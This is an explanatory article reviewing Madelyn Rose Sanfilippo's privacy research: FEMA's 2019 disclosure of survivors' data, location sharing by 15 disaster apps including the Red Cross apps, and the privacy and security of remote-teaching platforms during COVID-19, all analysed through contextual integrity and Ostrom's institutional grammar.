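# Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo on privacy in disasters and in the COVID-19 pandemic

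## Privacy as appropriate information flow, and what an emergency changes

Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo is an information scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Her profile at the university's School of Information Sciences lists among her interests the differences between written policies and what people and systems do in practice. Those differences are especially important in emergencies. Someone trapped by a flood wants rescuers to know where they are, but may not want an advertising company to know it, or anyone to know it a year later.

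*Disaster privacy/privacy disaster* (2020) is Sanfilippo's main study of the problem. It compares what 15 weather and disaster apps did with personal data, above all location, with what federal rules and the apps' own privacy policies said. The study is based on a theory of privacy that one of her co-authors, Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, had developed. Sanfilippo was then at Princeton, and her other co-authors were Yan Shvartzshnaider, of Princeton and New York University, and Irwin Reyes and Serge Egelman, who worked in Berkeley.

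The journal received *Disaster privacy/privacy disaster* on 31 August 2019 and accepted it on 18 February 2020. According to the university's publication record, the paper went online on 13 March 2020 and appeared in the September issue. It concerns hurricanes, earthquakes, wildfires and similar disasters, with some mention of shootings and terror attacks. It does not mention COVID-19. Sanfilippo's work on pandemic data is in separate publications.

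### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory, contextual integrity, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. People can therefore disclose information without losing privacy, which would be impossible if privacy meant secrecy. In an example from *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025), a patient tells the emergency services about a medical condition in confidence. The patient loses no privacy, because people largely accept that the emergency services should receive this information.

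What makes a flow appropriate depends on the setting. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, describe social life as a set of distinct domains, such as health care, education and commerce, each with its own roles, purposes and values. Every domain has norms about who may pass what to whom. To state such a norm, or to describe an actual transfer of data, one has to fill in five parameters:

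- the subject, meaning the person the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the information type;
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may pass from sender to recipient, such as consent, notice, need or legal duty.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum require all five because a description that lacks one is ambiguous. In this theory, "Location data is sensitive" is therefore not a privacy norm, while "A phone may send a missing person's location to a rescue team for as long as the search lasts" is much closer to one.

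The analyst then judges a new practice in two stages. In the version that Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider give in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, the analyst first compares the flow with the existing norms of its setting. If it conforms, the analysis stops there. If it breaks a norm, or if no norm covers it, the analyst weighs who gains and who loses by the practice, how it affects principles such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. A flow can break a norm and still pass this second stage, in which case the norm ought to change. This matters a good deal in disasters, where a helpful flow may well be one that people would resent on an ordinary day.

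The first stage requires knowing what the norms are, which is difficult in practice. Law is an obvious but imperfect stand-in. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. The disaster study relies heavily on written rules. Sanfilippo and colleagues acknowledge that their coding of policies records only what the rules prescribe, and they leave users' own judgements of appropriateness to later research. An app that breaks a rule in their study is therefore non-compliant, but showing that it also violated privacy in Nissenbaum's sense takes further argument.

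*The danger of contextual integrity*, a legal critique, makes a different complaint. It grants that the theory's complexity attracts scholars, but argues that in court the same complexity favours well-funded companies over aggrieved individuals. That seems a fair worry about litigation, but it applies less where a regulator has already written down who may receive what information, as the federal government had in the case described below.

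### How a disaster shifts the norms

People's expectations about personal data seem to loosen in a crisis. In *Disaster Information Flows*, a blog post that preceded the study, Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider wrote that norms swing between extremes, and that people who object to daily tracking may be comfortable broadcasting their location, and possibly their medical condition, to everyone nearby if it helps them survive.

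The evidence for this is plausible but rather thin. The 2020 paper quotes Luqman and Griss, who designed a coordination system for disaster teams and "believe victims may be willing" to give up some privacy, which is an expectation rather than a measurement. The paper also cites a survey by Apthorpe and colleagues, which found that people rate sharing as more appropriate in emergencies, but the survey was about smart home devices. Neither source shows how much more sharing people accept in an emergency, or with which recipients. Sanfilippo and colleagues cautiously conclude that the willingness is real and that organisations should not exploit it. Sharing a victim's location to find them may be appropriate during a disaster even when sharing their bank details is not.

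### The FEMA disclosure of 2019

The bank details come from a real case involving the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that handles disaster relief. One of FEMA's programmes, Transitional Sheltering Assistance, lodges displaced survivors in hotels. A contractor runs the programme and has to check survivors' eligibility at the hotel desk. The contract documents listed 13 data elements for this check, including the applicant's name, date of birth, the last four digits of the Social Security number and the dates on which eligibility began and ended.

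In March 2019 the department's inspector general reported in *Management Alert* (DHS OIG, 2019) that FEMA had also been sending more than 20 unnecessary data fields (the 2020 paper counts 20) on some 2.3 million survivors of Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria and the 2017 California wildfires. Six of these fields were sensitive: street address, city, zip code, the name of the applicant's bank, an electronic funds transfer number and a bank transit number.

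Sanfilippo and colleagues assess the case against the five parameters. The subjects were survivors who had applied for help, the sender was FEMA and the recipient was the contractor. These three were appropriate, since the programme could not have worked without them. The information type was wrong because FEMA sent fields outside the list of 13. FEMA also breached the transmission principle. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what federal agencies collect to what is authorised and necessary. DHS policy allows disclosure only to people who need to know, and a hotel contractor does not need a bank transit number to check someone in.

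Just after the six sensitive fields, the paper mentions names, birth dates and partial Social Security numbers as further data that FEMA released, which could mislead readers. FEMA did release them, but DHS OIG lists them among the 13 elements that the contractor needed, so they were not part of the excess.

The inspector general also reports that earlier versions of the sheltering programme required bank names and account numbers, which fits the theory well. Sending the same kind of data from an agency to its contractor could have been appropriate then but was inappropriate in 2017, because the data were no longer needed. Classifying bank details as "private" or "not private" would not capture this change.

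Transferring the surplus data to the contractor would have been inappropriate even with perfect security, so the paper treats the incident as a privacy failure and not a security failure. In September 2019, FEMA announced in *Survivor Privacy Incident* (2019) that it had removed the data from the contractor's system and had found no evidence that anyone had compromised it. This is limited reassurance, because the contractor kept logs for only 30 days and FEMA's own team found eleven security vulnerabilities.

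### Written rules and working rules

The study sorts the rules on personal data by who makes them. Exogenous governance means rules that outsiders impose on an app or organisation, such as federal law and agency directives. Endogenous governance means rules that an app or organisation sets for itself, mainly in its privacy policy.

Among the exogenous rules, FEMA's already make some provision for emergencies. The agency may collect identifiable information from public social media posts only when there is an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm, and it may not collect private posts even then. Other provisions are much looser. An exemption for "routine uses" lets FEMA share survivors' data with outside partners, without explicit consent each time, so that the partners can provide benefits and services. *Disaster Privacy/Privacy Disaster* (Sanfilippo, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues,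 2019), the conference version of the study, criticised federal rules for concentrating on information types. Such rules specify what kinds of data an agency may hold but leave readers to work out the permitted recipients and purposes.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, distinguished the rules written in official documents (rules-on-the-books) from the rules that people and systems follow (rules-in-use). At FEMA, the list of 13 elements was the rule on the books, but the rule in use was a data transfer script. FEMA checked that the contractor had received the data, but not that the transfer contained only the required fields. The contractor was not required to report the extra data and did not. Agency officials told the inspectors that they could probably change the script, but that coordinating the change between offices might take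 time. The script was quite possibly left over from an older version of the programme, although DHS OIG did not draw that conclusion.

To compare written rules with each other, Sanfilippo and colleagues use a grammar that Ostrom published with Sue Crawford in 1995. It breaks a statement about behaviour into components, and the more components a statement has, the more binding it is. The paper applies it to a FEMA rule about sharing personal data:

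| Component | What it specifies | The FEMA rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Who the statement applies to | FEMA |
| Aim | The action | share an individual's identifiable information with trusted third parties |
| Condition | When, where or how | when the individual has applied for aid and the information is necessary for services |
| Modality | Permission, duty, prohibition or hedging | may only |
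| Consequence | A sanction for non-compliance, or a penalty where consent is absent | or else contractors cannot provide aid |

The attributes, aim and condition alone make a strategy, in this case that FEMA shares data with trusted parties when an applicant needs a service. Adding "may only" makes the strategy a norm, and adding the consequence makes the norm a rule. The 2019 disclosure did not meet the condition in this table, because the extra fields were not necessary for the service.

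The last row, "or else contractors cannot provide aid", describes the consequence of not sharing data, and it is the survivor who suffers. As the paper breaks the rule down, nothing in it penalises FEMA for sending too much. The rule itself therefore encourages sharing, although the Privacy Act and the inspector general provide outside checks.

Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider later combined this grammar with contextual integrity. They linked the two through the Governing Knowledge Commons framework, a set of questions, adapted from Ostrom's work, about how a community manages the information it shares, including who belongs, who makes the rules and who bears the burdens. Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg, in *Privacy and Knowledge Commons*, a chapter first published as an article in 2018, had already found that contextual integrity and the commons framework each lack something the other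 has. Nissenbaum's analysis takes the origins of a setting's norms as given, whereas the commons framework covers who made the norms and whether the people affected had a say. The commons framework has no explicit moral standard, which contextual integrity supplies. The merged version, GKC-CI, appeared in a 2021 chapter by Shvartzshnaider, Sanfilippo and Apthorpe, *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons*, and then in their 2022 article, *GKC‐CI*. It keeps subject, sender, recipient and information type separate, whereas the grammar groups them as attributes, and it splits the transmission principle into aims, conditions, modalities and consequences.

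Splitting the transmission principle into separate parameters seems worthwhile. In the 2021 chapter, 284 American respondents rated data flows from smart home devices. Adding a condition such as consent or notice made a flow more acceptable on average, and adding advertising as the aim made it less acceptable. A single entry for "transmission principle" would hide that difference. However, *Automating Governing Knowledge Commons and Contextual Integrity (GKC-CI) Privacy Policy Annotations* (2023) notes that coding a policy for eight parameters is harder than coding it for five.

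### When the emergency ends

Sanfilippo and colleagues began the disaster study with questions they thought nobody was adequately asking or answering. They asked what counts as an emergency and when it begins and ends. They also asked what information is appropriate to gather, who should have access to it and under what conditions, and when that access should stop.

Most of these map directly onto the five parameters, but the question of what an emergency is does not, because it concerns the setting itself, which determines which norms apply. If a hurricane suspends the usual norm against tracking, someone has to decide when the emergency is over. FEMA's hotel programme partly settled this for its own benefits by recording start and end dates for each survivor's eligibility. In their earlier post, Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider had observed that many emergency apps kept tracking people who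 had opted in until they opted out or uninstalled the app, even if the emergency had passed.

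## What 15 disaster apps did with users' location

An app that keeps tracking people after a disaster may not be breaking any federal rule, because the federal rules on disaster data cover very few apps. Only three of the 15 apps that Sanfilippo and colleagues studied came from FEMA or one of its partners. The developers of the other twelve mostly set their own terms.

### The federal rules

The Privacy Act of 1974 sets general principles for how federal agencies handle personal information and leaves the agencies to apply them to new technology. Together with the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster relief, it allows FEMA to collect and share only minimal personal information, and only for relief and recovery. When someone asks for aid, FEMA's directives allow the agency to record their name, address, job title, contact details, social media accounts and other relevant details,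 such as their physical condition.

FEMA may share this information with trusted partners, the outside organisations it recognises as permitted recipients. They include other federal agencies, state, tribal and local governments, voluntary organisations, utility companies, hospitals, suppliers of medical equipment and private businesses that employ survivors. To pass the data on, partners have to document and justify a "need to know", for example because the next recipient is directly helping to deliver aid or because someone's life is in danger.

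The "routine uses" exemption is much looser. It lets FEMA share data so that partners can provide services, and exchange information about applicants with outside organisations to avoid duplicating aid. These purposes are sensible, but almost any dealing with a survivor could count as a service. Sanfilippo and colleagues found that the need-to-know condition is also hard to turn into a transmission principle. An aid worker can judge on the spot whether a colleague needs an address, but a developer has to decide in advance what an app will send. FEMA also had no explicit guidelines on collecting data through other organisations' apps.

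### The apps' own policies

The privacy policies did little to fill these gaps. The American Red Cross promised to share personal information only in accordance with the law, and in the same sentence disclosed that it shared information with vendors to "fulfill orders, manage data, and process donations and credit card payments". It did not name the vendors or explain what managing data involved. FEMA had one policy for its websites and its app, but assured only website visitors that it did not track them. In their conference version, Sanfilippo and colleagues add that neither organisation's policy mentioned location, although all three of their apps collected it.

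Several developers used a single policy for more than one app, which helps explain the vague wording. J Ruston Apps, which made My Hurricane Tracker and My Earthquake Alerts, was unusual in disclosing that it collected location at all. Its policy distinguished between a user's position, which it would collect only if the user enabled tracking, and "continuous" location permissions, which users accepted by using the app. The company would keep personal data for as long as the purpose required, with no fixed end date.

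Only one developer, Apalon, clearly explained when it would stop keeping users' data. Apalon, which made NOAA Weather Radar Live & Alerts, also specified who would receive the data and under what conditions. It was subject to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. One app is weak evidence, but it suggests that a demanding law can improve a company's own privacy policy.

### How the tests worked

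In *Sanfilippo examines privacy practices of disaster apps* (University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, 2020), Sanfilippo recalls that the project began when friends, relatives and colleagues affected by the 2018 hurricanes complained about getting storm notifications they had switched off. Some suspected that sharing their location in an earlier hurricane season had signed them up for indefinite tracking.

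The team chose 15 Android apps that were popular or that news articles and app stores had recommended for disasters. After coding the written rules, the researchers examined the apps in two automated ways. One was static analysis, which shows what an app is able to do by inspecting its code for the permissions it requests and the third-party libraries it contains. A library is ready-made code, often from another company, that a developer builds into an app.

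Dynamic analysis shows what an app does when someone runs it. The researchers used a modified version of Android that recorded each time an app requested location, contacts or other sensitive data. The system also intercepted everything the app sent over the internet, including encrypted traffic. Because the researchers knew the exact data stored on their test phones, they could search the traffic for those values and see which companies' servers received them.

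They then tested users' complaints by hand on virtual phones, trying every location setting in both the operating system and the apps. In 2018 they had also documented ten artificial registrants, entered through the Red Cross app in response to Hurricanes Florence and Michael. In June 2019 they searched for these registrants in Safe and Well, the Red Cross registry where survivors could post messages for their families.

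This design gives firm evidence of the data flows it detected, whatever the developer wrote in its policy. It gives much weaker evidence that an app doesn't send location, because an app that sent nothing in a short test might do so an hour later or during an actual storm.

### Where the location data went

Thirteen of the 15 apps collected the phone's location when opened, and seven transmitted it. Of the 142 third-party recipients of any data, 34 received location. Some apps also sent location to other apps, bringing the total to 42 recipients. *Disaster apps share personal data in violation of their privacy policies (University of Illinois News Bureau)* describes all 42 as third parties, without distinguishing the other apps. The Weather Channel Live Maps, MyRadar Weather Radar, and Storm Tracker: NOAA Weather Radar & Live GPS Maps shared location with roughly ten times as many third parties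 as the others.

The journal abstract says that 12 apps captured location at launch, while the results section says 13. The paper does not explain the difference, but the abstract's figure probably comes from the conference version, which covered 14 apps, 12 of which collected location. The team later added a fifteenth app, Global Storms, which also collected it. The counts of seven transmitting apps and of 34, 42 and 142 recipients are the same in both versions, so either Global Storms added nothing to them or the team did not update them.

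Collecting location at launch is also weaker evidence of a privacy problem than it may sound. Most apps asked new users for permission, and the conference version confirms that these prompts appeared during the dynamic tests. The FEMA app is among the 13, but Sanfilippo told the News Bureau that it collected no personal information unless the user opted in. It also kept the location on the phone. Sending location can be legitimate too, since a weather service needs some location to return a local forecast. The stronger evidence is that most of the purposes the authors identified for sharing location were unrelated to disaster relief.

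When location was switched off, ten apps removed local weather and warnings. The other five (both Red Cross apps, The Weather Channel Live Maps, Weather Underground and MyRadar) stopped following the user but still displayed the last location they had recognised. Reviewers had complained that some apps tracked them in real time even after they disabled location services, but the researchers could reproduce this only in the two J Ruston apps.

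Typing a location into one app could also change it in others. Entering a zip code or city in The Weather Channel Live Maps changed the location in four other apps, including both Red Cross apps. Entering one in Weather Underground changed it in The Weather Channel Live Maps. The Red Cross apps could therefore have a location for someone who had refused to give them one. Sanfilippo later told a conference held by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, that sharing a location with any of the five apps meant sharing it with all of them. In the paper's results, however, only The Weather Channel Live Maps updated all the others.

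### Four compliance groups

Sanfilippo and colleagues then compared each app's behaviour with exogenous (outside) rules and with the developer's own policy.

| Rules the app met | Apps |
|---|---|
| Both | FEMA; National Weather Service No Ad; NOAA UHD Radar & NWS Alerts |
| Exogenous rules only | MyRadar Weather Radar; Weather Underground; My Earthquake Alerts; The Weather Channel Live Maps; My Hurricane Tracker; Storm Tracker Weather Radar |
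| Its own policy only | Global Storms; Storm Tracker: NOAA Weather Radar & Live GPS Maps; Dark Sky; NOAA Weather Radar Live & Alerts |
| Neither | Red Cross Emergency; Red Cross Hurricane |

These labels are less reliable than the traffic data. The six apps in the second row include two of the three apps that shared location the most. The six count as compliant with outside rules largely because FEMA's rules do not apply to them, so the label does not show that they limited location sharing.

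The table's third row is the hardest to defend. The Weather Channel Live Maps and Storm Tracker: NOAA Weather Radar & Live GPS Maps had the same privacy policy, and both sent location to a great many companies. Yet the authors classed The Weather Channel's app as breaking only its own policy and Storm Tracker as breaking only outside rules. The conference version acknowledges that Storm Tracker is "not actually a violation of exogenous governance" and criticises it for looking like a government service. So Storm Tracker's place in the table seems to depend more on its name than on any rule that applies to it.

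NOAA Weather Radar Live & Alerts is in the same row as an app that followed its own policy, but according to the text, its practices were inconsistent with its policy. If so, it belongs with the Red Cross apps. It also collected no location data, so its supposed breach of federal rules must concern something else. Dark Sky collected only approximate location and transmitted none. In the FTC's transcript, *PrivacyCon 2020 Part 2* (FTC, 2020), Sanfilippo says that Dark Sky and Global Storms shared data inappropriately, but does not specify which data. She also calls the work "sort of a pilot study", which fairly describes this part of it.

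### The Red Cross apps

The Red Cross case is more serious because people have good reason to trust the organisation and because FEMA recognises it as a partner. When the researchers opened the Emergency and Hurricane apps, both sent the phone's location to Flickr, a photo-sharing service that is not a trusted partner of FEMA. The Red Cross privacy policy did not mention Flickr, so even users who read it could not have anticipated the transfer.

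Sanfilippo told the FTC that the data reached Flickr through a third-party library installed in the apps. She had told the Red Cross about the problem, which she blamed mainly on such libraries and on poor communication between its technology and policy staff. She saw no particular malice. If she is right, the people who wrote the policy may not have known what the software was sending.

The breach of FEMA's rules is less clear than the failure to disclose. The authors reason that FEMA restricts what its partners do with personal information, including location, and that sending location to Flickr served no permitted purpose. But the need-to-know limit applies to passing on data used to provide assistance, and the authors found no explicit guidelines for data collected through third-party apps. Sanfilippo told the FTC that the Red Cross had violated contractual obligations to FEMA, but the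 paper does not quote a contract.

The Safe and Well search could still find registrants who had kept the app in June 2019, months after the hurricanes. Registrants who had deleted it no longer appeared, but their home addresses remained in the data. To find someone, a searcher needed the person's name and either a phone number or a home address, which an abusive former partner could supply as easily as a worried relative. According to Sanfilippo's FTC talk, later updates partly corrected the open-ended tracking and easy access that users had complained about, but did not address this danger.

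Sanfilippo and colleagues probably overstate what such a searcher would learn when they write that anyone with the right details could find a survivor's current location. The American Red Cross's *Safe and Well Quick Reference* (2017), a guide for its staff, shows a search result with only a name, a date and a message such as "Currently at a hotel". In a public brochure, the American Red Cross promised not to display a specific location unless the registrant wrote one in a custom message. Even so, a survivor may not want a former partner to know that they are alive and staying in a hotel.

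### Private apps that look official

Five of the 15 apps used, or had once used, names suggesting that they came from the National Weather Service or its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Private developers made all five, and Sanfilippo told the News Bureau that neither agency had an app of its own.

During the study, app stores removed NOAA Now after complaints about deception, and it returned as Global Storms. Sanfilippo told the FTC that this was common, and that developers of such apps often changed the name but not necessarily the code. Removing an app by name therefore does little unless the stores also examine how it behaves.

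Two of the five apps with official-sounding names were among the three that met both sets of rules, because the tests did not detect them sending any sensitive data. Deceptive branding is still a concern, since it may lead people to share data they would have withheld from a company. The FTC can act against deception, but Sanfilippo told her university that these developers faced no other regulatory oversight.

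It is unknown how many people the apps' names misled. Sanfilippo and colleagues repeatedly write that apps violated users' expectations, but they inferred those expectations from reviews, policies and the apps' branding rather than asking users. The inference is convincing for a Red Cross user whose location goes to Flickr, but weaker for someone who downloads a free weather app and may already assume that it carries advertising. The proportions also may not hold for disaster apps in general, because the 15 prominent Android apps were not a random sample and the team did not test iPhone versions.

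### Fixing where and when data may flow

Sanfilippo and colleagues propose rules that cover every part of an information flow. After FEMA's disclosure to its hotel contractor, the inspector general told the agency to send only the required data and to have the surplus destroyed. The researchers agree but point out that this addresses only FEMA sending too much. It would not stop a partner's app from sending location data to an unsuitable recipient.

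They therefore want transmission principles to specify where and when data may flow, as well as what may flow. A rule might allow a relief organisation to receive a phone's location only inside a declared disaster area and only until the search ends. Almost every policy in the study lacked such an end date. Sanfilippo has also called for broader regulation that covers third-party developers. In the meantime, she advises people to decline data collection where they can and to delete emergency apps once the crisis is over.

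Time limits seem the most useful part of the proposal, because they are easy to state and fairly easy to check. But a better-written FEMA rule would not bind a private weather company, so the proposal's wider scope matters at least as much as its precision. Precise wording alone also would not have prevented the Flickr transfer if the Red Cross did not know about it. An organisation would also have to test its own apps, much as the researchers did.

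### Changes since the study

In a release note reproduced in APKMirror's *What's new in Hurricane*, the Red Cross announced that it would retire the Hurricane app in summer 2023 and move users to the Emergency app. The American Red Cross page *Stay Connected and Prepared with the Red Cross Emergency App* still promotes the Emergency app as a source of weather alerts and shelter locations. Neither page shows whether the current app shares location with third parties, and finding out would take a new traffic test.

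Safe and Well was still running in December 2020 but may since have closed. By May 2025 the American Red Cross no longer mentioned it on its page about finding loved ones. A directory entry, *Safe and Well* (New Jersey 211), still lists the registry but may be out of date. The Red Cross page instead offered help from local chapters, for example when the missing person was elderly or had a serious medical condition. With a caseworker involved instead of only a public search form, the Red Cross can ask why someone is searching.

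FEMA has become somewhat more specific about who can receive survivors' data and why. Its guidance for organisations requesting the data (FEMA, 2021) named governments, volunteer organisations, members of long-term recovery committees and, in rare cases, utilities and hospitals as possible recipients. Requests must aim to prevent duplicated aid or meet unmet needs. FEMA (2022) revised its routine uses to clarify how states and other responders should ask for information, and added checks with the Treasury of applicants' identities and accounts. FEMA reissued the rules in *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (FEMA, 2024) and confirmed in a 2025 notice that it would continue to rely on that version.

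The latest dispute is over whether another part of the government should have access to FEMA's data. In *FEMA and Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025), Elizabeth Webster reports that some members of Congress objected to giving access to the Department of Government Efficiency, which is not part of DHS. The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had reportedly said that the President authorised it to enter DHS's network. FEMA's records include survivors' Social Security numbers, incomes and bank details. FEMA may delay or deny aid to applicants who refuse to provide this information.

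## Sanfilippo's work on COVID-19 data

In September 2020, the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences reported that Sanfilippo saw many parallels between the disaster-app research and other emergencies, including pandemics. She said emergencies have "unique norms" and involve sensitive information. The University of Illinois News Bureau called the issues relevant to the health information collected during the pandemic. Sanfilippo told the bureau she wanted to know which lessons about educating consumers and protecting their privacy would apply in other contexts.

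These remarks were about where the research might lead. Most of her pandemic work ended up covering subjects other than infection records. The largest piece is about university teaching. She also worked on a poster about European contact tracing apps and a book chapter on education, health care and labour.

Sanfilippo also took part in a conference panel in 2020. *The use of ICT during COVID-19* (Yang, Fichman and colleagues, 2020) announced the panel's three questions: what role information and communication technologies (ICT) play in a global crisis, how they affect social order when control, autonomy and power shift, and what follows for theory and practice. The abstract describes a planned discussion of the six panellists' ongoing research and reports no results.

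### Remote teaching as an emergency data flow

When universities closed their classrooms in spring 2020, instructors needed software for video calls, chat and exams. Most of it came from developers who had not designed it for universities. Sanfilippo and six co-authors, including Shvartzshnaider, examined the consequences in *Virtual Classrooms and Real Harms* (Cohney, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021). Most of the team had worked at Princeton. The group posted a first version in December 2020 and presented the final one at a symposium on usable privacy and security in August 2021.

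They start from contextual integrity. In a physical classroom, norms and rules prevent secret recording and the automated extraction of data. In *New Research on Privacy and Security Risks of Remote Learning Software*, a summary of the first version, the team argues that moving the class online makes data collection much easier and weakens the social cues that discourage privacy harms. A lecture may have the same teacher, students and subject, but a software company now receives the conversation. The camera may also show classmates a student's home and signs of how much money the family has.

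The study reused much from the disaster-app project, including its codebook for breaking written rules into the parameters of information flows, and added several steps.

| Step | Disaster apps | Remote teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Outside rules | Federal law and FEMA directives | Federal student privacy law and 129 state laws |
| Providers' own rules | The apps' privacy policies | 18 privacy policies covering 23 platforms |
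| Negotiated contracts | None | 50 contracts from 45 universities |
| Users' views | App reviews and complaints | Surveys of 49 instructors and 14 administrators |
| Software tests | Code and traffic of 15 Android apps | Traffic and security features of seven desktop programs |

Two of the researchers applied the codebook to the same subset of policies to check that it gave consistent results. They agreed 86% of the time at first and 94% after discussing their differences and coding again.

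### What instructors and administrators reported

The surveys addressed a weakness of the disaster study, which had inferred users' expectations without asking them. Between July 2020 and January 2021, the team received 128 responses from instructors in several countries. The main results cover only the 49 who taught undergraduate or graduate students at US institutions.

Of these, 25 had security or privacy concerns. Fifteen worried that "private" chats or videos were not private, especially from other students, and nine worried that platforms did not keep intruders out of meetings. Five feared that platforms might share data with third parties. Instructors also worried about their own privacy. Two did not want students to see their homes, and one suspected that the university would use platform statistics to judge their teaching. Another instructor had tried to use a browser extension to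 block tracking on Blackboard, a course platform, but it interfered with the classroom functions.

The sample is small and probably not typical. The team recruited instructors through a social media post and a Slack group for people teaching remotely, which three of the authors had created. *Heads in the Clouds* (2021), a study of universities' move to cloud services, gives some support to the survey's results on which platforms universities used, because it reports similar internet measurements. Such measurements cannot confirm how many instructors were worried.

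More importantly, the researchers did not survey students. They describe a conflict between instructors who want cameras on and students who fear misuse of their video, but the evidence for both sides comes from instructors, one of whom wished to "force students to keep their cameras on". The student complaints that instructors passed on were mostly about poor connections, fatigue and difficulty talking to classmates. The conflict is plausible, but the survey does not show how common it was. Cohney and colleagues leave students' expectations to future work.

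Eight of the 14 administrators had no formal process for selecting a new software platform. Only four rated the importance of legal obligations, and three of them chose "moderately important". The authors infer that someone else at the university probably handled compliance. One administrator said the biggest change in the pandemic was the need for new kinds of software, such as proctoring tools that monitor students during exams, rather than for more video platforms.

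Online exam proctoring is the clearest case of instructors disagreeing about an emergency data flow. *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023) surveyed instructors at George Washington University who had taught remotely in 2020/21. Many had decided against proctoring tools because they worried about students' privacy and damage to trust, and doubted that the tools stopped cheating. The emergency required remote assessment but not proctoring, since instructors could set open-book exams or projects instead.

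### Student privacy law and the platforms' policies

The main federal law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, which Congress wrote for paper files. A university generally needs a student's consent to disclose records to outsiders. One exception lets it treat a contractor as a "school official" if the contractor is under the university's direct control and has a legitimate educational interest in the data. The government enforces the law by withholding federal funds from the university, a penalty that does not apply to a contractor such as an online platform.

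Cohney and colleagues criticise FERPA, much as Sanfilippo had criticised FEMA's rules, for specifying categories of information and recipients but not transmission principles. This goes too far, because consent and legitimate educational interest are both transmission principles. The narrower version of their complaint is more convincing. FERPA gives no specific guidance on what a platform may do with data it generates itself, such as a record of when each student logged in and for how long.

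State laws are often more precise. Of the 129 the team coded, 21 ban targeted advertising, and 11 states require affirmative consent before at least some student data may leave the school district. But legislators wrote most of these laws for schools, not universities. None gives students or their guardians a right to sue, so enforcement depends on state attorneys general, who have limited resources.

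Eight of the 18 privacy policies allowed the platform to share personal information with advertisers and marketers. In their summary of the first version, the authors write that such sharing conflicts with at least 21 state laws. Most of these laws protect schoolchildren, and a ban on targeted advertising is not quite the same as a ban on sharing data with advertisers. The finding is therefore better evidence that the policies conflicted with educational norms than that the platforms were breaking the law at universities.

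Most of the policies also allowed location tracking, which few classes need. The paper's text gives the number as 12, whereas a summary table gives ten. Twelve is probably right, because adding the five policies that ruled out tracking and the one that was unclear makes 18, the full set. According to the text, six policies mentioned ways of working out a location other than getting it from the device. Slack, for example, estimated it from third-party information, and Google could use searches. A student who switched off location on their phone might therefore still reveal where they were, much as a Red Cross app could pick up a location that the user had typed into a different app.

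### What the software tests could show

The researchers installed the desktop programs on a clean copy of Windows and intercepted the programs' traffic while logging in, holding a video call and ending it. Only BlueJeans and Slack contacted other companies' servers. BlueJeans used three analytics services. Slack contacted Gravatar, which supplies profile pictures, and Amazon Chime, which handled its video calls. The researchers accept that using such services may often be justifiable.

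This looks far better than the disaster apps, which sent users' location to 42 recipients, but the two results are hard to compare. Phone apps often contain advertising libraries, and the team did not run the mobile versions of these programs. It only read the permissions that seven Android apps requested, an average of 23 each. Intercepted traffic also doesn't show what a company does with data once it reaches the company's own servers. If a platform's policy allows it to share data with advertisers, it can do so from there, and a test on a student's computer would not detect it.

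The researchers therefore compared policies with behaviour less closely than in the disaster study. They looked for unexpected recipients and obvious security failures, and judged the policies mainly against laws and the survey responses.

The security tests were largely new. The team checked whether each program had standard defences against attack, and collected 32 publicly listed vulnerabilities from before June 2020. WebEx Teams had 15 and Zoom had 11. The team warned that such counts partly reflect how much attention security researchers give a product. Jitsi had only one listed vulnerability, but during the study its developers announced serious bugs that were not on the list. Popular products were not noticeably more secure than others, so a university could not safely choose a platform just because it was popular.

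### Contracts as a remedy

Universities can often obtain better terms than an instructor who signs up alone. They do this through Data Protection Addenda, contracts that supplement or override a platform's standard privacy policy. Governance through such a contract is partly exogenous and partly endogenous, since the university imposes conditions from outside but the platform has to agree to them.

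Some of the 50 contracts in the study included protections that Sanfilippo had found missing from disaster apps' policies. Under the University of Virginia's agreement, Zoom's obligations continue after the contract ends, until it has returned or securely destroyed all the university's data. Almost none of the apps' policies had set any end point. The University of Illinois obtained the right to host Zoom itself. Eleven contracts set different rules for different uses, such as teaching, research and medicine, and ten of these gave extra protection or scrutiny to data from university hospitals. The differences between contracts did not obviously depend on a university's wealth or size, which suggests that poorer universities can negotiate too.

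Cohney and colleagues conclude that the contracts made a significant difference to how platforms handled data, but their evidence supports only a significant difference in what platforms promised. The team read the documents but did not test whether a platform such as Zoom behaved differently for a university with a strict contract. In Ostrom's terms, the contracts are rules-on-the-books, and the disaster study had shown that an organisation as well-meaning as the Red Cross could fail to follow its own rules. The team also had access only to public agreements, which may be better than those that universities keep private.

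The authors advised universities to:

- ask instructors and students regularly about their concerns, using specific cases, and consider whether features such as recording put vulnerable groups at greater risk;
- negotiate their own terms on local hosting, third-party sharing and the platform's use of data;
- encourage instructors to use the versions that the university supports, because free versions come with weaker terms;
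- set clear principles for software and fix problems quickly as they arise, without a complex vetting process before purchase.

They also wanted regulators to penalise platforms that break the rules and to require basic security practices, as the FTC already does for financial institutions.

Even after so many tests, the authors advise against elaborate vetting because many problems appear only once people use a product. They also deliberately chose security measures that an administrator could repeat. A short traffic test before signing a contract would be consistent with both points. More importantly, a contract does not protect a class whose instructor has chosen a different tool. Two of the surveyed instructors mentioned using free alternatives because they disliked what the university provided. *Investigating the Security & Privacy Risks from Unsanctioned Technology Use by Educators*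 (2025) still described a lack of research on this habit and its effects.

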